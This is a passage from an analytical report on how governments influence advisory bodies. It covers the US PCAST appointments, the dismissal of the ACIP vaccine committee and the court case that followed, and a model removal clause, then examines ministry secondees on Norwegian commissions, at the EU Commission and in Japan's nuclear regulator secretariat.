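Trump named the first 13 members in March 2026. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, reports that almost all were current or former heads of large technology companies, among them Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The only university scientist was the physicist John Martinis. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members had come from universities, and only two were chief executives. Earlier presidents had also appointed people from companies,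 but usually heads of research or chief technology officers. The White House said it would soon appoint more members.

The government defends its choice of members by pointing to the council's purpose. The founding order describes a race for global technological dominance, which the United States is to win by "empowering entrepreneurs" and reviving its research institutions. It also says that ideological dogmas have brought politics into science. David Sacks, a co-chair, said the council would recommend policies to ensure that America wins in AI and other advanced technologies. People who run chip companies know things about supply, cost and electricity that few professors do. Some of the executives also have technical credentials. The National Academy of Engineering's *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Huang, Lisa Su of the chipmaker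 AMD and Sergey Brin of Google as members of the academy, and Martinis has a Nobel Prize.

Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that nearly every member has a direct financial stake in the policies under discussion. R&D World reports that Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. It also quotes Deborah Stine, who worked for the council under Obama, as saying that these councils typically reflect the priorities of the president who appoints them.

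Google is defending itself against the federal government in several competition cases, and federal export rules affect chipmakers. Executives from these companies can use a council seat to lobby for their employers, but they also have much more to lose than a tenured physicist if they contradict the president in public. Industry influence and presidential control can therefore reinforce each other when members' companies need something from the government.

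A government can also avoid the balance rule by keeping outsiders formally off the panel. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that outsiders may join the meetings of a panel advising the president without legally making it an advisory committee, provided they have no vote or veto. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October 2026 (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its members include the vice president and the defense secretary, while Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as external participants. If neither has a vote or veto, the government does not have to balance their views with anyone else's.

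### Removal: the American vaccine committee

Letting a minister remove members at will undoes most of the other protections. A nine-year term gives a member little security if the minister can end it at any time, and staggered terms slow a minister down only if the minister has to wait for vacancies.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, on who should receive which vaccines. Most private health plans must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to the patient. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members.

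Kennedy did not have to prove misconduct, because agency heads can dismiss individual members or whole committees at will, as Feinstein and Hemel had described five years earlier. He accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and said that a clean sweep would restore public confidence in vaccine science. His department added that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the members until 2028. Long terms are meant to cause that kind of delay, and the department gave it as a reason for removing the members.

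Conflicts of interest would be a reason to remove the members who had them, but Kennedy removed all the members at once and chose the replacements himself. The public health newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, which welcomed the later court ruling, reports in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* that the changeover took about two days and skipped the normal outreach and vetting. The court found that only about six of the 15 members then on the committee had meaningful expertise in vaccines, although the committee's charter requires such knowledge.

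The new committee downgraded the recommendations for vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B and for COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC, without consulting the committee, cut the number of diseases against which it recommends routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. According to *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate* in Malone News, a newsletter by one of Kennedy's appointees to the committee, the cut brought American practice closer to that of countries such as Japan, Germany and Denmark.

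Medical societies led by the American Academy of Pediatrics had sued, and on 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, suspended the January changes, the appointments of 13 of the new members and all the votes they had taken. According to the Academy's announcement, *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026), the judge considered the appointments likely to have broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Act's balance rule had done little to restrain presidents in Feinstein and Hemel's data, but here it helped block a government's appointments. The charter's requirement of expertise probably helped too, because it gave the judge a firmer standard than balance between points of view.

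The order concerned the people who replaced the 17 dismissed members. It did not reinstate the 17, and the committee has had too few members to meet since.

Kennedy's supporters argue that voters gave the administration a mandate to change health policy and that a judge has obstructed it. A lawyer for Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group Kennedy used to chair, makes a narrower point in tdefender's *Children’s Health Defense Will Appeal Rulings in High-Profile Vaccine Lawsuit*. The lawyer argues that the act says committees exist "solely for advisory functions", yet Murphy held that the government could not change vaccine policy without this committee, and then left it without members.

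This argument has some merit. When a law ties insurance coverage to a committee's advice, the committee is close to making decisions, and an elected government has a better claim to influence who sits on it. The medical societies answer that Congress chose to attach those consequences to the advice of experts, and that a secretary who can replace all the experts in two days is in effect advising himself. Kennedy could have waited for seats to fall vacant and filled them with people who shared his doubts and met the charter's requirements.

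The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 appointments, leaving the rest of the order in place. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer asked the appeals court to lift the suspension so that Kennedy could reconstitute the committee (Cyprus Mail, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). The judges seemed to doubt Murphy's remedy. The main difficulty, according to Malone and Malone, who support the government's side, is that the statute behind the order lets a court "postpone the effective date" of an agency's action, but these appointments had already taken effect (*The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*). One judge also asked whether the medical societies would have been harmed if the disputed committee had voted exactly as they wished. *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that a judge said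 he could not tell what authority the order rested on. The court could therefore restore the appointments without deciding whether the committee was balanced.

The appeal was still pending in mid-November. The CDC had called for nominations for new members on 30 October. After three cancellations, the next meeting was planned for 24–26 February 2027, according to Jaxen in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*.

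Litigation can stop a bad panel, but it is a slow and expensive way to get a good one, and meanwhile nobody is doing the committee's work. Regulators approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna in August 2026, but without a recommendation private insurers do not have to pay for it, and Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that some patients have paid for it themselves. Former members say the lack of a committee has also complicated the response to a measles outbreak, according to UA.News' *Three measles-related deaths reported in the US*.

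### A model clause

A founding act could include the following clause on removal:

1. The minister may remove a member before the end of a term only if the member is too ill to do the work, has missed three meetings in a row without good reason, has concealed a financial interest, or has committed serious misconduct.
2. A member's opinions, votes and published work are never grounds for removal.
3. The minister must consider each member separately, give written reasons and allow 28 days for a reply.
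4. A removal takes effect only after three people whom the minister did not appoint have confirmed the grounds. The minister must then send the reasons to parliament and publish them.
5. If a court finds a removal unlawful, the member returns to the council for the rest of the term.

If an American statute had contained this clause, Kennedy could not lawfully have dismissed the vaccine committee all at once. He would have had to show that each of the 17 members had concealed an interest, not just complain about the committee's conflicts in general. The fifth paragraph would also have given the judges in Boston an obvious remedy, which they have had trouble finding. The clause would have to be in the statute rather than the committee's charter, because a secretary can rewrite a charter.

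The clause would mainly have delayed Kennedy. By his department's estimate, he could have appointed a majority by 2028 by waiting for members' terms to end, and the clause does not restrict whom he chooses. It would not have stopped the CDC from changing the childhood vaccine schedule without consulting the committee, or required anyone to call a meeting. It also protects bad members as firmly as good ones. If Kennedy's appointees had taken their seats lawfully, the next secretary would have had to keep them until their terms ended.

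A removal clause would not have protected Joe Biden's advisers on PCAST. Trump's order founding his own council revoked the order that had established Biden's, so he did not need to dismiss the members one by one. A removal clause in a presidential order protects members only until a later order revokes it. Congress could put such a clause in a statute, but several judges have questioned whether Congress may regulate a president's personal advisers at all.

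## How seconded officials can shape a council's advice

A removal clause protects a council's members, but the secretariat usually writes much of the report, and its staff often come from a ministry. Veit and colleagues note that offices staffed by civil servants often support advisory bodies in Germany. Secretaries of Swedish inquiries are usually mid-level officials from the relevant ministries and central agencies, according to Pronin's *Public inquiries in Sweden and Norway* (2025). The ordinance on Swedish inquiries does not define what these secretaries do, but in practice they help draft the report.

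Seconded officials can put far more time into a council's work than its members do. The nine members of the imaginary Coastal Defence Council meet eight days a year, for a total of 72 working days, plus whatever they read at home. Its five officials from the water ministry, if they work full time, put in about 1,100 days a year. The members can question the officials' work, but they don't have time to redo it.

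### From the first paper to the final draft

The officials' influence starts with the first paper, which usually describes the problem, what the ministry has already tried and the available options. Members can easily argue against an option they dislike, but if one is missing, they have to think of it themselves. If the paper's title is "Strengthening our coastal defences", moving villages inland looks like a departure from the task. *How bureaucrats shape political decisions* describes how officials, by managing the flow of information, similarly affect which problems and solutions politicians consider. Outside experts are harder to steer because they know the subject, but they seldom know the ministry. An ecologist on the council may be unaware that the ministry once ran a successful relocation scheme.

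The officials then choose the evidence. Suppose a sea wall costs €60 million to build and €2 million a year to maintain, while moving the village costs €120 million once. Without discounting, the wall costs €110 million over 25 years and €160 million over 50, so it is cheaper over any period shorter than 30 years. If the ministry's standard model covers 25 years, the officials can run it correctly and report that the wall is cheaper. Members will learn how much the result depends on the period only if one of them asks.

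Choosing witnesses works in much the same way. An official may need only an afternoon to line up four engineers the ministry already knows, but weeks to find people from a village that has moved. Tight deadlines make this worse. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Utvalgsarbeid i staten* (2024), the Norwegian government's guide for temporary commissions, warns that a commission with less than a year may struggle to collect new data or do heavier analysis. Such a commission will probably use the ministry's existing figures.

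Whoever writes the first draft decides what counts as a main finding, which doubts go into a footnote, and whether the government "should" do something or "could consider" it. Council members mostly comment on this draft. They don't have the days it takes to rewrite a chapter, so the draft's structure tends to survive even if they correct many sentences.

After each meeting, a secretary has to turn hours of discussion into a few paragraphs. Members rarely agree on exact words, so the secretary interprets what they meant. A secretary who thinks a proposal is unworkable may honestly remember the discussion of it as less conclusive than it was. If the revised draft arrives the evening before the next meeting with no changes marked, members will notice only the changes to passages they remember well.

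Officials in the secretariat also know before almost anyone else what the council is likely to conclude. If they warn the ministry, it has months to prepare a response instead of a few days after publication. It might send new figures, ask to see the chair, or announce its own policy first. Some contact of this kind is official. Pronin reports that Swedish inquiries must keep the ministry that appointed them informed about their plans, in whatever way the ministry decides. An inquiry can describe its plans without revealing its conclusions, but a secretary who hears every discussion and has lunch with former colleagues may find it hard to keep the two separate.

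At each of these stages, seconded officials also have to consider their next appraisal and posting in the home ministry. By then, the chair who could vouch for their work will be back at a university. An official who helps the council discredit the ministry's cost model may earn the chair's gratitude but face an awkward return to the ministry. That prospect can influence the official's work even if nobody makes a threat.

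### Influence without bad faith

Seconded officials can do nearly all of this while trying to be helpful. Ministries tend to lend people who know the subject and have usually spent years working on the current policy, and most of them probably think it is fairly sensible. They phone their ministry colleagues because those colleagues answer, and they advise against a proposal because they remember the trouble a similar one caused.

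*How bureaucrats shape political decisions* lists public spirit, professionalism and self-interest among officials' motives. A conscientious official and a careerist could therefore give the council much the same draft, and members would have no good way to tell the two officials apart. A ban on taking instructions from the ministry would also prevent little of this influence, because officials who already share the ministry's view don't need any.

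Officials can also push a council away from the ministry's position. An official whose superiors rejected a good idea may see the council as a second chance to get it published. So evidence of capture has to come from how secretariats full of ministry staff behave, not from their staffing alone.

### The Norwegian commissions

Hesstvedt and Christensen have studied this in the most detail. They first interviewed 11 academics and 15 civil servants, most of whom had worked on at least two commissions, under seven ministries. To check how common some of the practices were, they then used data they had compiled on 413 temporary Norwegian commissions active between 1990 and 2017. Each commission had at least one academic member, and together they had 4,066 members and 1,452 secretaries.

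Academics often led the commissions, but ministry officials did most of the secretarial work.

| Role | Share who were academics | Share who were ministry officials |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 48% | 4% |
| Members | 26% | 10% |
| Secretaries | 6% | 63% |

The average commission had 3.5 secretaries, 1.72 of them from the ministry that had appointed it. About half of all secretaries therefore helped write advice to their own employer, while roughly one in seven came from another ministry. Senior ministry officials also sat as members, but averaged only 0.53 per commission.

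The finance ministry placed more of its own staff in secretariats than any other ministry and had the highest number of senior officials among the members. The culture ministry had the fewest of both. The finance ministry still stood out after the researchers allowed for the size of each secretariat. Its secretariats were also larger, with 395 secretaries across 75 commissions, or more than five each, compared with about two each for the culture ministry's 15 commissions. This fits the expectation that strong ministries exert the most control, but Hesstvedt and Christensen acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. A commission on taxation, for example, may simply need more people who can do calculations.

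In Norway, the cabinet discusses a commission's members and terms of reference, but the appointing ministry alone chooses the secretaries. A ministry that loses a cabinet argument over who should chair a commission can still choose who writes for the commission.

Most of the academics interviewed valued the secretaries' knowledge of the subject, but several also described conflicts. One said that a secretary would object whenever members departed from the direction he wanted. Another said that the secretariat had made major changes to a chapter between meetings, and wondered, "Who had really decided this?" The secretariat had removed points the members had agreed on and added new material.

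An academic who chaired a commission for the finance ministry told the commission's secretaries to follow the chair's instructions and be loyal to the commission. This made the secretaries furious. The chair concluded that the secretariat should not be in the ministry.

One civil servant interviewed said that the finance ministry has a representative on its commissions who can speak and make proposals, and that the secretariat warns this person early if it thinks things are going wrong. Ministries can also put pressure on secretaries. Another official said that colleagues who had worked in secretariats for the labour ministry came back frustrated, feeling that the ministry had controlled them quite closely.

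None of the civil servants remembered a minister intervening while a commission was at work. Academics who objected to officials' behaviour rarely said so in public, which Hesstvedt and Christensen attribute to the blurred line between expertise and pressure. For example, a professor who complained that a secretary had pointed out practical difficulties would seem oversensitive.

Hesstvedt and Christensen also looked for signs that politicians choose friendly academics. Interviewees had said that left-leaning and centre-right governments each return to academics used by earlier governments of their own bloc. The researchers therefore counted academics who had served on several commissions, always for the same political bloc. The average commission had 0.57 of them among its 2.55 academics, or more than a fifth. Finance commissions had significantly more than others, and culture commissions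 fewer.

This measure probably exaggerates political selection. If each bloc made half the appointments and ignored politics, half of the academics appointed exactly twice would still have served only one bloc. It would also count an expert whose subject came up twice under one long-lived government.

*Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions* (Forum and Hesstvedt, 2025) now provides better evidence on the same point. It matched 15,124 commission members with lists of election candidates from 1972 to 2023 and found that a quarter of the members had ties to a party. A party's members became more likely to be appointed when it entered government, especially straight after the cabinet took office. But each party's presence on commissions also followed its share of seats in parliament, so governments appointed many opponents. These findings support the interviewees' account of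 politicians, but they concern commission members rather than secretaries. The same is true of the much larger Nordic dataset in *Experts in governance* (*Policy & Politics*, 2025), which covers more than 6,700 commissions in four countries.

Hesstvedt and Christensen state that their study measures attempts at control, not the effect of those attempts on the advice. They did not compare early drafts with published reports, or compare commissions that had many ministry secretaries with similar commissions that had few. Treating each ministry secretary as an instrument of control also assumes part of what a critic of secondment needs to prove, since the ministry may have sent someone because the commission needed a person who could run the tax model. Evidence from 11 academics cannot show how often secretaries rewrote text across 413 commissions.

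The figures include anyone employed by a ministry, whether or not they were formally seconded. The Norwegian guide says ministry staff more often work for commissions part time, while outside secretaries usually work full time, so many of the ministry employees counted probably kept part of their normal job.

Norway appoints its officials on merit, and the researchers are unsure whether this makes the officials' influence more or less of a problem. Officials who trained in the same disciplines as the experts may already agree with them, which leaves less disagreement to control, but they can also pass for independent experts more easily. In Norway the complaints came out in anonymous interviews, whereas ministry staffing became a public controversy at Japan's nuclear regulator and in South Korea's ferry inquiry.

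### Whose side secondees take

The best research on secondees' loyalty is about the European Commission, the EU's executive, which borrows more than a thousand officials from national governments and other employers. Those employers keep paying them and expect them to return. The Commission's rules require secondees to act only in its interests and forbid them to take instructions from home. If secondment divides officials' loyalties, the effect should be visible at the Commission.

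In a 2011 survey, national officials seconded to the European Commission tended to lean towards the Commission rather than their own governments. *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) describes the survey, which went to all 1,098 secondees then working at the Commission. About 400 replied. It asked how far they acted as representatives of the Commission and of their own government, and how much weight they gave to each side's interests when they put forward a proposal. The researchers subtracted one score from the other to see which side secondees favoured.

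The same survey tested whether secondees who expect to go home favour their government more, as they might if they worry about their next job. The researchers found only weak support for this. The Commission's treatment of its secondees mattered more, and those who felt on an equal footing with permanent staff behaved more like them. The journal version, Trondal, Murdoch and Geys's *On Trojan Horses*, concludes that secondees are in practice likely to be fairly independent of their governments.

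*The Compound Machinery of Government*, by Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol, draws on 50 interviews and three surveys. The surveys covered 72 secondees, nearly all from Nordic countries; 46 Dutch officials who were then at the Commission; and 51 Dutch officials who had been there earlier, most of whom had returned to Dutch government. The table gives the share who felt fairly or very strongly loyal to each body.

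| Loyal to | Nordic secondees | Dutch secondees | Former Dutch secondees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit they worked in at the time | 84% | 98% | 90% |
| The Commission as a whole | 69% | 70% | 42% |
| Their national government | 5% | 13% | 45% |
| Their home ministry | No figure | 73% | 77% |

In all three groups, large majorities saw secondees as independent experts, and at most 7% saw them as representatives of their country. The researchers' explanation is that nobody can pay full attention to two organisations at once, so officials mainly adopt the concerns of the one they work in every day. When they go home, their loyalties largely shift back. The Dutch figures fit this explanation, although they compare different people instead of following the same people over time.

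Related work reaches similar conclusions. Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015), in *Representative Bureaucracy and the Role of Expertise in Politics*, found that organisational ties explained better than most personal characteristics whether secondees saw themselves as experts. JEPP Online's *The design of autonomy* reports high autonomy even among staff of the EU's diplomatic service, although governments guard foreign policy closely. Jarle Trondal co-authored all this research, so results from another team would also be useful.

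An official can apparently take a salary from one organisation, expect to return to it, and still work sincerely for another. This counts against the view that secondment normally leads to capture.

But 73% of the Dutch officials serving at the Commission still felt loyal to their home ministry, slightly more than felt loyal to the Commission as a whole. The researchers classify this as loyalty to a policy field rather than to a country, which makes sense if the question is whether national governments control the Commission. For an advisory council, though, loyalty to the home ministry is the kind that matters. Half of these officials were also in touch every week with the Dutch ministry in their field, compared with 6% of the Nordic group. They seem to have added a new loyalty without dropping the old one. The surveys did not cover what they did when the two conflicted.

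The interviews suggest that conflicts were fairly rare because home ministries took little interest. One Dutch secondee's boss visited the Commission department where the secondee worked and didn't think of dropping in. Many secondees kept up contact on their own initiative, partly because they hoped their employers would remember them for promotion. So the career incentive existed even where the ministry wanted nothing in particular.

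There were exceptions. One former secondee said that a manager at the Commission had used him to leak information to his Dutch organisation. Another had to assess documents from his own department, and his criticism annoyed his colleagues at home. Several Dutch and Scandinavian officials believed that France directed its secondees much more deliberately, but the three surveys included no French officials who could confirm or deny it.

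These studies all rely on what secondees say about themselves or each other. Trondal and colleagues acknowledge that secondees may want to present themselves well, and few would admit in a survey to working for the wrong side. Officials who apply to go to Brussels may also like the EU more than their colleagues do, so some of their loyalty may predate the secondment.

### The case for secondment

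Officials know things that a council badly needs and that academics seldom know, such as which clause in a law causes the difficulty and how a benefits office really handles a claim. The Norwegian academics who complained about secretaries respected their knowledge. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, the ministry responsible for the Norwegian guide, likewise expects ministry secretaries to keep a commission well informed and its assessments realistic.

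Seconded officials also make it easier to get data. An outside council may need a formal agreement to use tax or hospital records, and then spend months finding out what the variables mean. A seconded official may already have permission to use the database, and will remember that the definition of a "household" changed halfway through the series. Without that help, the council could have less evidence and depend more on whatever summary the ministry chose to send.

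Councils sometimes take seconded officials because they need staff quickly. Recruiting an analyst from outside can easily take four months, counting the advertisement, the interviews and the notice period, while a ministry can lend one within days. A council that has to advise on an epidemic by the end of the month cannot wait for a fully independent secretariat.

Secondments also save money, at least for the council. The budgets of most British advisory bodies would hardly pay for two experienced analysts. Small councils also have trouble keeping good permanent staff because they have no senior posts to promote them to, whereas a secondee can do two years of interesting work and then return to a normal career.

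Governments are more likely to be able to act on advice if someone has worked out the details. Since 2024, Swedish inquiries whose proposals cost public money have had to say how the government should pay for them and provide detailed impact assessments. According to Pronin, the government introduced these rules after criticism that earlier assessments lacked detail. Few professors of social policy can draft a bill and estimate what it will cost each municipality. Swedish ministries are small and rely on inquiries to prepare much of their legislation, so a report without this work would leave them a lot to do.

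A returning official can also explain the council's reasoning when the ministry decides what to do with the report. This benefit may fade quickly, because the former Dutch secondees felt much less loyalty to the Commission than those still serving there. But it might last long enough if the ministry decides within a few months.

The alternatives to seconded officials have their own biases. A junior researcher who works as secretary may need a reference from the chair and will hesitate to tell the chair that a favourite theory is wrong. Consultants usually hope for another contract, quite possibly from the same ministry. The council's own career staff want it to survive, which depends partly on the government. All of these replacements will also know less than seconded officials about how government works.

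These arguments strongly support having some officials in a secretariat, but they are a much weaker case for letting the sponsoring ministry fill all of it, since two or three good officials can supply most of the knowledge. The Norwegian guide likewise warns that ministry staff may find it hard to be independent enough and that having no outside secretaries can be a disadvantage.

The guide's advice on members is less convincing. It notes that fewer ministry officials are now members of commissions, and suggests that they can contribute their information and realism equally well from the secretariat. But when an official is a member, everyone knows whom they work for, and the other members can outvote them. Those checks are weaker for an official in the secretariat, who has no vote but writes the text.

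### What decides between loyalty to the council and to the ministry

The Norwegian and European findings can be reconciled if officials adopt the outlook of the organisation where they spend their days. Secondees to the European Commission move to Brussels, often for several years, and work under the Commission's managers. In 2007, the Commission had about ten permanent policy officials for each seconded one. A Norwegian ministry official who works part time for a commission may keep the same desk, manager and lunch companions, and may have no commission office to go to between meetings. The explanation that Trondal and colleagues give for secondees' loyalty to the European Commission would therefore predict that these Norwegian officials stay loyal to their ministry.

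Equal treatment also has a different effect in a small council. Secondees in Brussels could compare themselves with permanent colleagues and learn the Commission's practices from them. If all five secretaries of the Coastal Defence Council come from the water ministry, they bring the ministry's habits and have no colleagues who work differently. An economist from elsewhere might ask why the cost model stops after 25 years.

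The home ministry's stake in the advice probably matters even more. A Dutch official at the Commission may spend months on a file that hardly concerns The Hague, whereas the water ministry will closely read a report about its own sea walls. An official from the justice ministry could bring the same general knowledge of government to the council without a wall-building programme to defend. The studies of secondees did not test this directly, but it follows from how little interest most home ministries took in their secondees.

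The career incentive may have looked so weak in the 2011 survey because managers cannot easily punish a secondee for work they do not know about. If the home ministry is also the sponsoring ministry, its managers know exactly what the council wrote and can often guess who drafted it. The incentive is therefore probably stronger in an advisory council than in the Commission, although nobody seems to have measured it in councils.

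Members can offset some of this if they have the time. A chair who works two or three days a week can instruct the secretaries, read each new draft and write the most contentious chapter, while one who appears six times a year mostly approves other people's work. Having time does not guarantee control, as the Norwegian chair with the furious secretaries found, but a council whose members lack it depends on the secretaries' goodwill.

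The risk also depends on the subject of the advice. Even a secretariat staffed entirely by ministry officials may do little harm on a new problem, where the ministry has no settled position to defend. The risk is greatest when a strong ministry asks a council to judge a policy and lends the council the officials who designed it.

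## Two cases of ministry staffing: Japan's nuclear regulator and South Korea's ferry inquiry

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) regulates nuclear plants, and South Korea's Sewol commission investigated the sinking of a ferry. Neither was an advisory council, but both are useful for judging councils because they had legal guarantees of independence, ministry officials held important staff posts in them, and those officials' actions are unusually well documented. Most of the evidence comes from leaked papers, press briefings and criminal trials. Both bodies could harm a ministry more than a council can, so officials probably had stronger reasons to interfere with them.

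### Why Japan separated its regulator from the industry ministry

Before the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) promoted nuclear power and also supervised its safety through an agency it controlled. Parliament separated the two jobs with the *Act on the Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority* (2012). The NRA formally belongs to the Environment Ministry, but its chairman and four commissioners "exercise their authority independently". Most advisory councils give their members less protection. The prime minister needs the consent of both houses of parliament to appoint NRA members. They lose their seats on grounds such as taking a job with a nuclear company, but otherwise the prime minister can dismiss them only for incapacity or misconduct, and only with the consent of both houses.

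The commissioners rely on a secretariat that works under the chairman's orders. The government built it largely out of METI's old safety agency, so most of its first officials came from METI. *原子力規制庁の運転期間延長事前検討の分析* (Matsukubo, 2022), an analysis for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group critical of nuclear power, gives this as the reason for the NRA's no-return rule. The rule bars the secretariat's officials from transferring to government offices that promote nuclear energy, so they have less reason to please those offices.

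The rule has gaps. During the NRA's first five years, the law allowed exceptions for unavoidable reasons. The rule also covers only particular offices rather than whole ministries. The NRA's *原子力規制委員会の業務運営の透明性の確保のための方針の改正* (2023), a revision of its transparency policy, lists these offices. The list covers most of METI's electricity and nuclear policy staff, and the nuclear offices of the science ministry and the Cabinet Office. It leaves out METI's trade departments, so an official could apparently still return to METI to work on something else. The rule also does not stop METI officials from joining the secretariat or rising to lead it.

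By July 2022, former METI officials held the secretariat's top three posts for the first time. Matsukubo (2023), in *原子力規制庁・資源エネルギー庁の運転期間延長事前検討問題*, calculated partly from a government answer to a member of parliament that former METI officials made up 16% of all staff but 47% of senior staff, and filled all five of the highest posts. The no-return rule may even have contributed, because officials who could not go back to METI's nuclear offices had to make their careers in the secretariat. These officials were not secondees, and the figures do not show that METI placed them there.

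### Seven meetings without minutes

After the accident, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. The limit was in the reactor regulation law, which the NRA administers. In July 2020, however, the commissioners said the NRA should not give an opinion on how long Japan should use its reactors, because that was a policy question.

On 27 July 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked which energy measures needed a political decision. The next day METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (the energy agency) met officials from the NRA's secretariat, the first of seven meetings by the end of September. The secretariat later described the meetings at a press briefing, published as the NRA's *原子力規制庁記者ブリーフィング* (2022).

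| Date in 2022 | What happened, according to the secretariat |
|---|---|
| 28 July | The agency said METI had begun work on a bill that would also amend the NRA's reactor law |
| 19 August | The agency showed what the amendment might look like |
| 22 August | The secretariat objected that parts of it were for the commissioners to consider |
| 6 September | The agency asked for papers the secretariat would send to the government's legal office, and the secretariat refused |
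| 15 September | The agency showed draft slides for a meeting of its own nuclear committee; the secretariat then asked it to delete a passage on future safety rules |
| 22 September | The agency reported on the committee's meeting |
| 28 September | The secretariat told the agency what the commissioners wanted it to explain |

The first six meetings took place before the commissioners had asked for anything. On 28 September they told the secretariat to invite the energy agency to explain its plans. On 5 October, after hearing the agency, they ordered a review of the safety rules for ageing reactors.

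The secretariat's leaders had already begun to study new rules on 23 August and had assigned three more officials to the responsible division on 1 September. Around 24 August the deputy head told Toyoshi Fuketa, then the NRA's chairman, that the commissioners would probably have to respond to the government's plans, but did not mention the meetings. Shinsuke Yamanaka, who succeeded Fuketa in late September, did not hear what the two sides had discussed either. Nobody had taken minutes. NRA rules required records of meetings with nuclear companies but not of meetings with other parts of the government.

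An editorial in the Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper, also reported dozens of phone calls. It was published on 6 January 2023 and survives as RNA News' *Credible nuclear regulation needs independence, transparency* (2023). At the December briefing, the official who had led the secretariat's side said that he usually dealt with his counterpart by phone, but that they seemed always to have met in person on this subject. Without records, outsiders cannot determine how many calls there were or what they covered.

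The contacts came to light on 21 December, when CNIC published a leaked slide that the secretariat's legal office had made for the Environment Ministry in late August. The slide set out METI's plan to move the lifetime limit into the Electricity Business Act, which METI administers, and the secretariat's own ideas for new safety checks. Also on 21 December, the commissioners approved a basic policy on such checks, as Jiji Press' *「60年超」対応方針を了承 原発の運転期間延長* (2022) reported.

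### Information or coordination?

The secretariat replied that it had only received information and had not consulted or coordinated with the energy agency on safety rules. Its list of meetings partly supports this, since it records that secretariat officials twice told the agency to keep out of the NRA's business and once refused to give it papers. Yoichiro Kurokawa, the secretariat's head of general affairs, agreed that coordinating before the commissioners had discussed the matter would have been wrong. But he also said that no written rule forbade it and that "coordination" had no strict definition. A reporter at the briefing pointed out that people normally call it coordination when one office asks another to change its draft.

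Other papers make the secretariat's account harder to accept in full. On 23 August its leaders received three options for changing the law, all of which moved the lifetime limit to METI. In remarks reproduced by Matsukubo, Kurokawa conceded that this suggested the influence of the energy agency's idea, although he said the leaders had hardly discussed the options. Matsukubo also quotes a remark in the energy agency's papers that it was important for safety regulation not to appear loosened. He asks why the secretariat did not break off the talks when it read this, or at least tell the commissioners.

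Even so, the meetings may not have changed the outcome. The commissioners had said two years earlier that reactor lifetimes were not their concern, so they might well have given up the 40-year limit anyway. Some officials had expected such a request for years. But Fuketa told the Asahi in January 2023 that the commissioners had hardly considered changing the limit and had seen no need to. Yamanaka told parliament that the NRA had examined the question thoroughly over five years.

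An effect on speed is easier to see. The commissioners approved the basic policy eleven weeks after ordering the review, and Kurokawa accepted that the early preparation had probably helped.

### The chairman's defence and a new rule on records

Yamanaka said he had decided on his own to invite the energy agency, after following news of its committee's meeting on 22 September. He saw nothing wrong with the contacts, because the commissioners make the final decisions. But the secretariat had prepared the options they voted on. The Asahi added that the NRA's code of conduct describes its duties as work that the commissioners and secretariat do together, so the secretariat has to be independent too.

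Other commissioners were more critical when they discussed the matter on 28 December, according to the NRA's minutes. Akira Ishiwatari said it was inappropriate that nobody had properly reported to the commissioners between July and late September. Commissioner Sugiyama did not want officials to wait for permission before gathering information, but thought they should have told the public about the contacts. Commissioner Ban said that without records the NRA could not prove it had made no secret deals. He suggested keeping minutes of every meeting with an office covered by the no-return rule, since it was already clear which offices those were.

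The commissioners adopted his idea in January 2023. The secretariat must now publish the date, participants, papers and a summary of each such meeting, and normally at least two of its officials must attend. Even a courtesy visit counts if it lasts more than five minutes. But the rule applies to meetings in conference rooms and similar settings, and the Asahi noted that it would not cover phone calls. Nor does it ban officials from sending papers to the energy agency as a substitute for a recorded meeting, which they may not do with a nuclear company. They only have to file whatever someone would later need to reconstruct a decision.

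Kurokawa, who had to draft the rule, doubted that it would be enough. He told the commissioners that officials should have known to keep minutes without a rule, given the NRA's commitment to transparency.

The handling of the papers from the seven meetings suggests he was right to worry. In early January 2023 an official from the secretariat collected a fresh set from an energy agency official at Kasumigaseki station in Tokyo. According to the secretariat, someone had scribbled unrelated phone notes on its own copy, which it then threw away. When reporters asked in February about papers changing hands on a station platform, Kurokawa said he did not think anyone did such things. The secretariat confirmed the handover in March. It had also released three pages of its internal discussions, mostly blacked out. One reason Kurokawa gave for the redactions was that the pages contained embarrassing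 expressions, according to an article by the journalist Nozomi Masui, reposted by RNA News as *“Confusion to the public” and “embarrassing expressions”* (2023). The energy agency disclosed its own papers at the end of March.

By then the commissioners had already voted four to one, in February 2023, to remove the lifetime limit from the NRA's law, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. Ishiwatari voted against, saying that the NRA should uphold the existing law and had no need to take the lead in changing it. He also objected that the new system does not count time a reactor spends shut down for NRA safety reviews, so the longer a review takes, the older the reactor may be when it closes (Sakagami 2023, *規制委で何が*).

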